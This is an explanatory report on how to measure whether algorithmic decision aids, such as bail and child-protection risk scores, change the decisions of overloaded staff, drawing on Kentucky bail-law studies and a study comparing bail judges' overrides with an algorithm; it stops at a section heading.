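# Measuring whether decision aids in use change outcomes when staff are overloaded

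## What has to be measured, and why override rates are not enough

A decision aid is a score, alert, recommendation or summary that software gives to a person who keeps the final decision. Some bail judges see scores for the risk that an arrested person will miss court or commit a new crime. Child-protection staff see scores for the risk that a child will end up in foster care, doctors see alerts about infections and drug interactions, and some asylum officials read summaries written by a language model. These staff usually have more cases than they can examine carefully. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that American child-protection agencies investigate about half of the reports that reach their hotlines. The choice of which reports to investigate matters because most children in California with a first confirmed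 finding of maltreatment between 2014 and 2019 had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated, according to *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a child-protection score.

### From the screen to the person

An aid helps someone only if it appears for that person's case, the official looks at it, the official decides differently than they would have alone, and that decision leaves the person better off.

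Accuracy tests, which developers normally run before launch, do not measure any of this. Haim and Vaithianathan studied a score from 1 to 20 that a large county in the western United States offers to the teams who screen reports of child abuse. The model behind the score reaches 76.2 percent on a standard measure of accuracy, which means that when it compares a child whom the authorities later removed from home with one whom they did not, it gives the removed child the higher risk about 76 times in 100. The calculation does not involve the screeners, so the figure would be the same if no team opened the score, or if the score only repeated what the teams had already gathered from the file.

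Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, make the same point about medicine, where the physician sees the alert but the outcome is the patient's. They conclude that a null trial result may mean that a useful prediction reached the physician in an unhelpful way. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, cite a study of early-warning scores in Wisconsin public schools that found only small effects on students. The study's researchers could say little about why, because they lacked data on what teachers did after seeing the scores.

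### Override and deference

Most systems can log what the aid recommended and what the official decided, so the easiest behavioural measure to compute is the override rate, which is the share of recommendations where the official's final decision differed from the aid's recommendation. A low override rate does not necessarily mean that the aid is steering people.

Steering, though, is a matter of deference, which means deciding as the aid recommends in a case one would have decided differently without it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, give the corresponding formula. They define a person's reliance level as

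$$\gamma = \Pr[\,a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}\,]$$

where $a$ is the final decision, $y^{AI}$ the aid's recommendation and $y^{H}$ the person's own view before seeing it. The condition after the bar is essential, because where the two views agree, following the aid and ignoring it look exactly alike.

Staff deciding alone would disagree with the aid in a share $q$ of cases. If the aid never pushes anyone away from its own recommendation, the override rate is $q(1-\gamma)$ and the aid changes a share $q\gamma$ of all decisions.

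| | Would disagree if deciding alone | Give way when they disagree | Override rate | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 5% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Office B | 20% | 75% | 5% | 15% |

An auditor who had only the logs would write the same report on both offices. Yet switching off the aid would change no decisions in office A, while in office B about one person in seven would get a different decision. The share of decisions the aid changes equals $q$ minus the override rate, and the logs do not record $q$.

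A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, measured how often a judge disagreed with a decision aid's recommendation with and without seeing it. At a first hearing, the judge chooses between cash bail, which the arrested person must deposit to go free, and a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. A formula that uses the Public Safety Assessment, a set of three risk scores, recommends one or the other. The researchers had the recommendation computed for every case but showed it to the judge in only about half. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report that the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of the 943 cases without it and in 24.5% of the 948 cases with it. Showing the recommendation therefore produced a net reduction in disagreement of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), or a little under a fifth, which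 could not be determined from the 24.5% override rate alone.

An aid can also change decisions without changing the overall rate. The judge set cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the recommendation and 25.6% with it. But cash bail became more common where the formula recommended it (from 43% to 52%) and less common where the formula recommended a signature bond (from 15% to 11%), and the two changes almost cancelled out in the total.

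An override rate also mixes good overrides with bad ones. In the laboratory experiment *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode 30.5% of the advice they received. Correct advice accounted for 20.8 percentage points of that and incorrect advice for 9.7. Since the advice was right 75% of the time, participants rejected 28% of the correct recommendations and 39% of the incorrect ones. They were only slightly able to tell the two apart, and they accepted about three in five of the incorrect recommendations. Working out how much of this was automation bias, meaning deference to a wrong recommendation, again requires knowing how many of those mistakes they would have made unaided.

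Guo and colleagues split the loss from poor use of an aid into two parts, one from following it too often or too seldom and another from following it in the wrong cases. An office could therefore have the ideal override rate and still override the aid in the wrong cases.

There are two ways to observe deference. Researchers can record each person's first decision before showing the advice, or compare people who get the advice with people who do not. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses both to reanalyse earlier experiments. Asking for a first decision shows deference in each case, but it takes time and may make people more careful, which matters in an overloaded office. Using a comparison group does not change the work, but it shows deference only on average. Most evidence from working offices comes from comparison groups, so its reliability depends on how those groups were formed.

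### How to find out what would have happened without the aid

In a randomised trial, chance decides which cases or which staff get the aid. Let $Y$ stand for whatever is of interest, a decision or a later outcome. The estimate is a plain difference of averages:

$$\text{effect} = \bar{Y}_{\text{aid}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{no aid}}$$

Random assignment makes the two groups alike apart from the aid, but the comparison also assumes that the aid in one case does not influence the decision in another. That may not hold when one judge handles both kinds of case. Raji and Liu (*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, 2025) point out that the Dane County judge saw the score only for even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to be consistent might ignore the score, or apply its patterns to the odd-numbered cases too. Either habit would shrink the measured difference,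 so a court that adopted the score for everyone might see a larger one. The trial's researchers tested for such spillover and found none, though Wang and Baiocchi note that the researchers acknowledged the test may have been too weak to detect it. Randomly assigning the aid to officials instead of cases removes the problem but requires many officials. Staff may also change how they use an aid as they get used to it.

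Often nobody ran a trial, but a rule, fault or accident decided who got the aid. That is a natural experiment, and the Kentucky bail law that Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studies is one. Here the groups may differ from the start, so researchers compare changes instead of levels. The method is difference-in-differences, the change in a group that got the aid minus the change in a group that did not:

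$$\text{effect} = (\bar{Y}_{\text{aid, after}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{aid, before}}) - (\bar{Y}_{\text{none, after}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{none, before}})$$

Suppose an office with a new score goes from investigating 50% of reports to 44%, while a neighbouring office without one goes from 48% to 46%. The estimate is a fall of 6 points minus a fall of 2, or 4 points. In practice researchers usually fit a regression,

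$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Group} + \beta_2\,\text{After} + \beta_3\,(\text{Group} \times \text{After}) + \dots$$

and read the effect off $\beta_3$, with the dots standing for characteristics of the case and the staff.

All this depends on the assumption of parallel trends, which is that the gap between the two groups would have stayed the same without the aid. Nobody can check this directly, because the aid was introduced. Researchers can check whether the gap was steady before launch, but that doesn't prove it would have stayed steady afterward. If the gap was already widening by a point a year, the standard method counts that widening as an effect of the aid. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) proposes projecting the earlier widening forward and subtracting it, which assumes instead that the gap would have kept changing at the same rate.

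Large organisations seldom switch an aid on everywhere at once. A staggered rollout introduces it in different units at different dates, so that later units serve as a comparison for earlier ones. For units that start at date $g$, the effect at a later date $t$ is

$$\text{effect}_{g,t} = (\bar{Y}_{g,t} - \bar{Y}_{g,g-1}) - (\bar{Y}_{\text{waiting},t} - \bar{Y}_{\text{waiting},g-1})$$

where "waiting" means units that still lack the aid at $t$. Parallel trends must now hold between every wave and the units still waiting. Guidance on this has shifted. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, describe the case of two groups and two periods as well understood, and practice beyond it as sometimes ad hoc. The habitual tool, as Callaway and Sant'Anna (2025), in *Introduction to DiD with Multiple Time Periods*, explain, is a single regression with a term for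 each unit and each period. Its weakness is that it can use units that already have the aid as the comparison for units just getting it.

Suppose an aid lowers the share of needless investigations by 2 points in its first year and by 6 in its second. Office 1 starts using it in 2024 and office 2 in 2025. Between those years, the share falls by 2 points in office 2 and by a further 4 in office 1. Comparing office 2 with office 1, which already had the aid, makes the aid appear to have raised the share by 2 points. Econometricians call this a "forbidden comparison". *Staggered Adoption DiD Designs with Misclassification and Anticipation* (2025) warns that the risk grows when records give the wrong start date or when people change their behaviour before the official start. Both seem likely in an office that trains its staff weeks before launch.

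If the organisation draws the order of the units by lot, the rollout becomes a stepped-wedge trial. The lottery matters because managers otherwise tend to have reasons for who goes first, such as the keenest ward or the one in most trouble. Randomising the order rules out that kind of systematic bias, as Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues (2015), in *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?*, argue. It does not remove the calendar. Periods without the aid come mostly early and periods with it mostly late, so anything else that changes over time can pass for an effect. The usual model therefore includes time explicitly:

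$$Y_{ijl} = \beta_0 + \beta_j + \theta X_{ij} + u_i + e_{ijl}$$

Here $Y_{ijl}$ is the outcome of person $l$ in unit $i$ during period $j$, and $\beta_j$ is the effect of anything that affected all units in that period. $X_{ij}$ is 1 once the unit has the aid, and $\theta$ is the aid's effect. The term $u_i$ covers lasting differences between units, and $e_{ijl}$ covers everything else. Under this model, all units share one time trend, and the aid shifts it by the same amount in every unit and period.

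Hemming, Taljaard and Forbes (2017), in *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples*, show how much adjusting for time can change a result. Ten English midwifery teams received, in random order, training intended to make them offer a procedure more often. The procedure's rate rose from 44.3% of women before training to 46.4% after, an odds ratio of 1.11 (above 1 favours the training). After adjustment for time, the odds ratio fell to 0.78. Neither odds ratio was statistically distinguishable from no effect, but the apparent benefit came from a rise that was happening regardless of the training.

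### Using differences between staff

One more design exploits the fact that officials differ. Where a rota sends each case to whoever is on duty, similar people meet strict and lenient officials as if by lot. In New Jersey in 1932, criminologists found that the most severe judge imprisoned 57.7% of convicted defendants and the most lenient 33.6%, an example that Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie (2025), in *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics*, retell. With $D$ for the decision and $p(J)$ for the rate at which the assigned official makes it, the effect of the decision is

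$$\beta = \frac{\text{Cov}(Y,\,p(J))}{\text{Cov}(D,\,p(J))}$$

With two officials, the effect of an investigation is the difference in injury rates divided by the difference in investigation rates. If one official investigates 60% of reports and 5% of the children are later injured, and the other investigates 40% and 6% are later injured, an investigation lowers the risk of injury by 1 percentage point divided by 0.2, or 5 points. This figure applies only to children whom one official would investigate and the other would not. It measures the effect of the decision on the outcome, not the effect of the aid.

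The assumptions are demanding. Cases must be assigned to officials effectively at random, which fails if certain judges sit at certain hours or specialise in certain cases. Officials must affect outcomes only through the decision under study, which fails if a bail judge also decides whether the defendant gets a court-appointed lawyer. And when the effect varies from person to person, a strict official must detain everyone a lenient official would detain.

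### Being offered an aid and using it

For 4,681 reported families, *Better Together?* randomized whether the screening team could consult a score. Such a trial measures the effect of offering staff the aid, whether or not they look at it, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect. This is often the right quantity for a manager, who can install an aid but cannot make anyone think about it.

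The effect of use is harder to get at. Comparing cases in which staff opened the score with cases in which they did not will mislead, because staff may open it precisely when a case is worrying. The standard remedy is to divide:

$$\text{effect of use} = \frac{\text{effect of availability}}{\text{rise in the share of cases where staff used the aid}}$$

If making the score available lowers the investigation rate by 3 percentage points, and teams look at the score in 60% of the cases where they can, then looking at it lowers the rate by 3 / 0.6 = 5 points in the cases where they look. This division is valid only if a score that nobody opens has no effect. Haim and Vaithianathan make this type of estimate for their county, but they interpret it cautiously because the sessions with access to the score may have differed in other ways.

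### Outcomes that nobody sees

If an aid changes decisions, evaluators need outcome data to know whether the new decisions are better, but some outcomes exist only for certain decisions. This is the problem of selective outcomes. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering it while working for a small-loans company, which had repayment records for the people its loan officers accepted but none for those they refused.

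Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 arrested people and detains 20. Eight of the 80 miss court, a failure rate of 10%. A decision aid would also have detained 20 people, but only 10 of them are people the judge detained. The other 10 were released by the judge, and 4 of them missed court. The aid would instead have released 10 people the judge detained, and we don't know how many of those would have missed court. Between 4 and 14 of the aid's 80 releases would therefore have failed, a rate of 5% to 17.5%. The judge's 10% falls within that range, so these records can't show whether the aid or the judge was better.

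A randomised trial solves part of this problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that it can measure the difference in errors between a judge with the aid and a judge without it, although the total errors of each remain unknown. In a hypothetical trial with 100 people in each arm, the judge without the aid releases 80, of whom 8 miss court and 72 do not. With the aid, the judge releases 82, of whom 7 miss court and 75 do not. Because people are assigned at random, both arms contain about the same number, $N$, who would appear if released. The judge wrongly detains $N - 72$ of them without the aid and $N - 75$ with it, which is three fewer. The judge also wrongly releases one fewer person with the aid, so total errors fall by four whatever the value of $N$. The method requires that the aid affect people only through the decision, so the judge must not, for instance, tell the defendant about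 the score. In the real Dane County data, decisions moved towards the recommendation, but the method showed no significant improvement in their accuracy.

Comparing officials with the aid acting alone is harder, because no court lets the aid act alone. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) use the as-if-random assignment of bail judges. Lenient judges release people whom strict judges would hold, so the outcomes for those people can be observed. The researchers extrapolate from these outcomes to people whom hardly any judge releases. They then compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that they don't mistake strictness for skill. The problem of missing outcomes largely disappears when an outcome is recorded for everyone, as with children's injuries in hospital files.

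### Why workload resists study

Workload means the number of cases waiting or open relative to the staff available. Comparing how often people follow an aid on busy and quiet days is a poor way to study the effect of workload, because the cases differ too. Reports from schools at the start of term differ in kind as well as number from those in a quiet week in August. Managers also respond to pressure by moving work around. In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, a screening team has one hour for up to four reports. On less busy days, a later team can take any reports left over, but on busy days the lead supervisor decides them alone. A difference between busy and quiet days could therefore reflect how one experienced supervisor decides compared with a group of caseworkers, rather than time pressure. The aid can also change the workload if it leads staff to open fewer investigations.

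Randomising the aid gives sound estimates of its effect on busy days and on quiet days. The difference between those estimates does not isolate the effect of pressure, because the cases differ between busy and quiet days, and often the staff do too. To isolate it, the pressure also has to vary for reasons unrelated to the cases, such as a chance staff shortage or a time limit set by an experimenter.

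Theory does not settle the matter, because two plausible accounts point in opposite directions. On one, pressure makes people lean on the aid, since checking it takes time they do not have. Schechtman and colleagues cite work by Snyder and others which found that people rely on algorithms when they must decide quickly. On the other, pressure makes people ignore the aid. Raji and Liu formalise a version of this in their "capacity constraint" model, in which a judge can act on only so many warnings:

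$$J_{i+1} = b - f(\text{share of cases so far with a high-risk warning})$$

$J$ is the probability that the judge follows the aid when the two disagree, $b$ is the judge's starting level, and $f$ grows with the number of warnings. Both accounts may be right about different recommendations, because an overloaded official has reason to welcome advice that closes a case and ignore advice that creates work.

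Override rates do not show how often a decision aid changes what staff decide. Suppose that on quiet days staff would disagree with the aid in 10% of cases and give way in half of those, so they override it in 5% of cases. On busy days they read the files less closely, would disagree in 25% of cases, and give way in 70% of those. The override rate rises to 7.5%, and a supervisor watching it would conclude that staff had become more independent under pressure. But the share of decisions the aid changed has risen from 5% to 17.5%.

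## Bail in Kentucky: a law that changed the recommendation but not the score

In June 2011 Kentucky attached a recommendation to a risk score already available to its bail judges. Most agencies introduce a score and a recommendation together, so nobody can tell which one changed staff decisions. Because Kentucky introduced the score first, Albright could estimate how much a recommendation changes decisions when the prediction behind it stays the same.

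### Bail by telephone

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court employee called a pretrial officer interviews the defendant and phones a judge within 24 hours. In eight sample calls Albright listened to, the officer gave the defendant's name and age, the risk information, the charges and an account of the incident from the police report. The defendant is not on the line, and no prosecutor reviews the case first. Within a few minutes, the judge decides whether to set cash bail, which Albright calls "money bail", or to require no payment for release, which Albright calls "lenient bail".

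The score came from the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions used to predict whether someone would miss court or face a new arrest before trial. A case already pending added 7 points, for instance, and a prior felony conviction added 1. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Judges heard only the risk level.

House Bill 463 took effect on June 8, 2011, after a decade of sharp growth in the state's incarcerated population. It recommended lenient bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for people at high risk. A judge who disagreed had to give the officer a reason, but a couple of words, such as "flight risk", were enough. The law also required the call to include the risk level, which had previously been optional.

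The legislature was asking for a large change. About 90% of cases scored below the cut-off of 14, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32%. A cut-off of 4 would have matched the judges' existing rate. Ranking people by risk doesn't determine how many should be released without paying, so the legislature made that choice itself and used the recommendation to push judges toward it.

### Separating the recommendation from the score

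Albright analysed about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 18, 2011 to June 30, 2013, when the scoring formula did not change. Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which gained a recommendation under the law, with high-risk cases, which did not. The difference-in-differences estimate is that lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31%, an increase of about half. Rates of lenient bail in the two groups had moved in parallel before the law. Afterwards, the rate rose by between 10 and 20 percentage points at every score from 0 to 13, but hardly changed for high-risk cases.

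Before the law, judges set money bail in 69% of the cases that the recommendation would cover. If the law changed the decision in 15 of every 100 such cases, judges still overrode the recommendation and set money bail in about 54%. That is more than twice the override rate in Dane County, yet showing the recommendation had a smaller effect there.

But the recommendation may not have caused all of the 15-point change. The bill was about 150 pages long, and it also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. That would have changed who reached a judge, so Albright dropped those offences from the sample. A harder problem is that the risk level was optional before June 2011. If some judges had not been hearing it, the law gave them a prediction as well as a recommendation, and the 15 points would include the effect of both.

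Albright compares people who scored just below and just above the cut-off of 14. Once the law was in force, those just below were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail. Three things could explain this gap: the recommendation, the label "moderate" instead of "high", and the lower likelihood of a felony record among people just below the cut-off. Before the law, only the last two were present, and the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting this from 12.7 leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation, an increase of about 40% on the 16% of people just above the cut-off who got lenient bail.

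That subtraction assumes that judges always heard the risk level before the law. To find out how often they did, Albright turned to the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. There the gap was 9.9 points after the law and 2.0 points smaller before it, which suggests that judges had been using the level in about 80% of cases. The two gaps at the upper cut-off then become

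$$R + L + F = 12.7 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8L + F = 6.5$$

so that $R = 6.2 - 0.2L$. If felony records explain none of the earlier gap, $L$ is about 8.1 and $R$ is 4.6 points. If the label explains none of it, $R$ stays at 6.2. Divided by 16%, these two values give roughly the 30 to 40% that Albright reports for cases near the cut-off.

The range is uncertain. Albright had less than three months of data from before the law, because the state had altered the scoring formula in March. The 2.0-point difference behind the 80% figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. In a 2024 version of Albright's paper, the estimate near the cut-off was 7.6 points, or almost 50%.

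A simpler check supports the same conclusion. Some people faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors, so judges learned nothing new from the words "low risk". The share of this group given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

The design cannot separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of having to give a reason for departing from it, because both took effect on the same day for the same cases. It also cannot separate the effect of the recommendation from that of its source, the state legislature. Judges might give less weight to the same recommendation from a software vendor.

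### The cost of a visible mistake

Albright's explanation for the Kentucky law's effect is that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a mistake. Most judges already knew the risk level, so the law should have changed very little if recommendations worked only by informing judges about risk.

A judge's error is visible when someone released without bail commits a crime, but because of selective outcomes, nobody can show that a judge was wrong to keep someone in jail. *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*, a Minneapolis Fed article that quotes Albright, suggests that this imbalance may push officials towards harsher decisions.

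In Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when

$$P_{\text{jail}} \times c_{\text{jail}} \;<\; P_{\text{misconduct}} \times c_{\text{misconduct}}$$

The left side is the chance that money bail keeps the person in jail, multiplied by the resulting loss to the judge. The right side is the chance that a person released without money bail will miss court or be rearrested, multiplied by the blame the judge would receive. Suppose money bail would keep a defendant in jail half the time, with a loss to the judge of 1, and the risk of misconduct is 20%, with blame of 4. The left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.8, so the judge sets money bail. If the judge can answer critics by pointing to the legislature's recommendation, and this halves the blame, the right side falls to 0.4 and the judge grants lenient bail without having changed their opinion of the defendant.

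The direct evidence for this account is anecdotal. After New York changed its bail law, judges there routinely said in court that the law had forced them to release people. A school therapist, discussing software that flags patients at risk, asked how anyone could let a person go after the system had rated them high risk. The second example suggests that a harsh recommendation would make officials harsher through the same mechanism.

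Other explanations also fit the Kentucky numbers. Agreeing with the recommendation saved the judge from having to give a reason. Judges may also have felt some obligation to obey the legislature. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) develops a theory that recommendations alter preferences directly, and cites experiments in which people followed advice more closely if they saw it before forming their own view. Albright's results count against the idea that judges responded only to information, but they do not distinguish among the other explanations.

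Evidence from elsewhere makes it more plausible that recommendations have their own effect on decisions. Albright cites a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of arithmetic mistakes in sentencing guidelines, which found that wrongly high or low recommendations affected the sentences people received. Albright also cites Hausman's work on US immigration detention, where release rates fell by 50% after the agency removed release recommendations. But the agency changed its predictions at the same time, so the effect of removing the recommendations cannot be isolated.

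Kentucky's bail calls were short both before and after the law. The study therefore shows that judges who decide in minutes respond to a recommendation. It does not compare busy judges with less busy ones, so it cannot show whether a heavier workload would have made judges respond more.

### What happened to release, crime and racial gaps

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the legal scholar and economist Megan Stevenson used records of more than a million criminal cases to study whether the Kentucky law changed who was released before trial. Bail decisions changed markedly after the law, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Some defendants can pay money bail, so a more lenient decision saves them money without changing whether they get out.

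Stevenson found that even these changes eroded over time as judges returned to their earlier habits. The liability account does not obviously predict this, since the recommendation still offered judges the same protection. Perhaps judges became less attentive once the law was no longer news, or perhaps a few bad cases taught them that the recommendation offered little protection. The state also replaced its scoring tool in July 2013, so a comparison across that date mixes the fading with the effect of the new tool. An evaluation that stopped after the first few months would have missed the decline.

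Missed court dates and crime before trial both rose. Simulations had suggested that much better results were possible. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues estimated that letting an algorithm make bail decisions could cut jail populations by 42% with no change in crime.

Kentucky never really tested that estimate. In the simulation, the algorithm makes every decision and keeps crime constant by selecting better both whom to hold and whom to release. Kentucky's judges made the final decisions and overrode the recommendation in about half of the cases it covered. The law also recommended only leniency and gave judges no new advice about the people most likely to offend. Releasing more people without holding others instead would normally lead to some extra misconduct, no matter how good the score is. Better-chosen overrides might have brought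 the results closer to the simulation, since Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

Defendants with the same score received the same recommendation, but its effect differed by race. In the 2024 version of the study, Albright estimated that the rate of lenient bail rose by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the two groups had received lenient bail at similar rates before the law, but afterwards the rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. Across all defendants, the gap was 9.3 points, compared with the 3.3 points that differences in risk levels alone would have produced if judges had followed the recommendation in every case.

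Most of the racial difference in the law's effect came from differences in how judges responded to it. When Albright allowed for those differences, the racial difference shrank by about three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with a larger share of Black defendants had responded less, by about 4 points for every 10-point increase in that share. The reason is unclear, and the relationship is not statistically significant after controlling for whether the county is rural. Stevenson likewise found no effect on racial disparities in detention after allowing for regional differences in trends. The statewide gap remains despite these results, because Black defendants in counties where judges ignored the law benefited less from it, even if those judges treated everyone alike.

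### Release without a judge

Between 2013 and 2017, Kentucky's counties adopted Administrative Release, under which pretrial officers released some defendants without calling a judge. To qualify, a person needed a score below 8 on a new scale of 2 to 12 and charges limited to specified non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours, such as shoplifting or driving without a licence. Certain types of arrest, including those on warrants for missing court, did not qualify. About 21% of all cases met the conditions. Because no person made the final decision in these cases, Administrative Release was not a decision aid in the sense used here.

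*No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) compared eligible and ineligible people in the same county, before and after that county joined, across 99 counties. Release on recognizance, which requires no payment now or later, rose by 50.5 percentage points from 19.8%. Money bail fell by 20.6 points from 32.9%. The rest of the rise came from a fall in unsecured bail, which a person pays only after missing court or being rearrested. The rise would presumably have been larger if the court records had identified eligibility perfectly. In the counties that joined last, where the procedure had settled, release on recognizance rose from 20% to 90%.

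The share of people released within a day also rose by 13.7 percentage points from 76%, and eligible people spent 42% fewer hours in jail. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 points. Rearrests rose by 0.7 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. For every additional person who missed court, the group as a whole spent 26 fewer days in detention.

The 50.5 points and the 15 points from the earlier law are not directly comparable, because one counts lenient bail, which includes unsecured bail, and the other counts only release on recognizance. Money bail is the measure the two studies share.

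| | Money bail before | Change | Share of money bail removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 recommendation, all low- and moderate-risk cases | 69% | −15 points | 22% |
| 2011 recommendation, misdemeanours with no risk factors | 34% | −15 points | 43% |
| Administrative Release, eligible cases | 33% | −21 points | 63% |

Automatic release cut money bail by nearly three times as large a share as the recommendation did across all the cases the recommendation covered. Much of that difference arose because the two policies covered different kinds of cases. Among people with trivial charges and no record, whose initial rate of money bail was almost the same as in the automatic release group, the recommendation reduced money bail by about two thirds as much as automatic release did. Judges seem to have been easier to persuade when they had less to fear from releasing someone.

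Even the closer comparison is rough. The two groups differ somewhat because someone with a short record could still qualify for Administrative Release. The programs ran years apart and used different scores, and the 2011 law remained in force, so automatic release replaced decisions by judges who were already receiving advice. Automatic release also removed the wait for a judge's decision. Albright found that it shortened detention even for people who would otherwise have received unsecured bail and owed nothing up front, so part of the fall in jail time did not come from overruling reluctant judges.

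Unlike the earlier program, the later one could not lose its effect through judges returning to old habits. Its measured effect on release grew over the first few quarters, which court staff attributed to better administration. But Albright followed each county for only about a year after it joined, which is too short to compare with the slow decline that Stevenson found.

Albright estimates that, among people who would otherwise have faced money bail, automatic release without a judge led 12% of those who would have come to court to miss a date, and 4.6% of those who would have avoided rearrest to be rearrested. Whether the second figure is statistically significant depends on the method. An earlier study by Ouss and Stevenson had found that money bail made little difference to misconduct, but it examined a discretionary reform that reduced the use of money bail by only 5 percentage points.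 Such a reform can miss these effects because officials may apply it mainly to the people they consider safest, and its results are then a poor guide to what would happen if it applied to everyone.

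## Are the overrides right? Bail judges and Swedish job-centre staff

Kentucky's judges set money bail in about half of the cases where the law recommended against it. Whether those overrides were mistakes depends on which defendants the judges chose. A judge may know something the score leaves out, such as a threat against a witness, or may be reacting to a detail that predicts nothing. To find out, researchers have to compare the results of the judges' decisions with those that following the aid would have produced.

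Outcomes after an override don't show on their own whether the override was right. Angelova and colleagues studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, where an algorithm recommends releasing or detaining each defendant. Among the people the judges released, those the algorithm had recommended detaining were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or be rearrested than those it had recommended releasing. The algorithm can therefore rank people by risk, but the judges didn't necessarily choose badly, because any judge who wants to release more people than the algorithm's designers did will have to release some riskier ones. When a judge detains someone the algorithm recommended releasing, we can't observe whether that person would have missed court or been rearrested.

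### Comparing judge and algorithm at the same release rate

The city's judges receive a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm recommends detention when the new-arrest score is 6, which happens in about 16% of cases. In 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020, the judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

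For each judge $j$, Angelova and colleagues calculate

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M^{\text{alg}}_j$$

where $M_j$ is the misconduct rate, meaning the share of the people released by the judge who missed court or were rearrested. $M^{\text{alg}}_j$ is the rate there would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. A positive $\Delta_j$ means that the judge chose worse than the algorithm. A judge who overrides the algorithm only to release more people, but otherwise follows its ranking, gets a $\Delta_j$ of zero.

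The researchers estimate the second term using the court's rota of about 60 judges, which assigns people arrested at the same time and place to strict or lenient judges more or less by chance.

Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 15% of those released commit misconduct. To release the same number, the algorithm would release everyone with a score below some cut-off. Among people below that cut-off, one of the judge's colleagues releases 80%, of whom 11% commit misconduct, and another releases 90%, of whom 12% do. Extending a straight line through these two results to a judge who releases everyone below the cut-off gives 13%, which is the algorithm's misconduct rate. The judge's $\Delta_j$ is therefore 15 − 13 = 2 percentage points.

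The researchers did this with 62 judges and a series of cut-offs. They estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if released, as would 13.8% of those the algorithm recommended releasing. They did not have to extrapolate far, because many judges release nearly everyone with a low score. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for every possible outcome among the remaining people, they still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Without the rota, the same kind of allowance put that share anywhere from 0% to 98%.

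The main estimate is that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it and 10% did better. On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points (standard error 0.5), about 15% of its usual level.

The researchers also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than random selection would have, but this figure is much less certain (standard error 14.1). The people the judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, compared with an estimated 14.7% for everyone. Taken literally, these rates mean that the judges jailed people who were safer on the whole than those they released. But the 14.7% has a standard error of 1.0, so the figures are also consistent with judges doing about as well as chance.

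### What the better judges did differently

The estimates are too noisy to grade most judges individually, although a judge's performance in the first half of their cases helped predict their performance in the second half. To look for causes, Angelova and colleagues separated the judges who very probably did worse than the algorithm from the rest. The weaker group raised misconduct by 3.5 points relative to the algorithm, and the stronger group lowered it by 1.5.

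The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. Counting overrides, or sorting them by type of case, would not have revealed the difference between the groups. A judge's experience, sex, race, party and past work as a prosecutor did not predict which group the judge was in, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

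The stronger and weaker judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. The weaker judges were much less likely to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither is very informative about risk. They were more likely to release people for whom a pretrial officer had noted a warning sign such as a threat to others, which does predict misconduct. They also set money bail more often, while the stronger judges more often used supervision and drug and alcohol conditions.

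The weaker judges also reacted to unrelated cases. After a hearing for someone accused of committing a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' rate barely changed. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

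These are associations among 62 judges, so they don't prove that training the weaker judges to use different information would improve their decisions. The hearings generally last less than five minutes, and judges usually decide beforehand from the report, but the researchers did not measure workload, so the results don't show how pressure affects decisions.

### Judges who follow recommendations often and judges who seldom do

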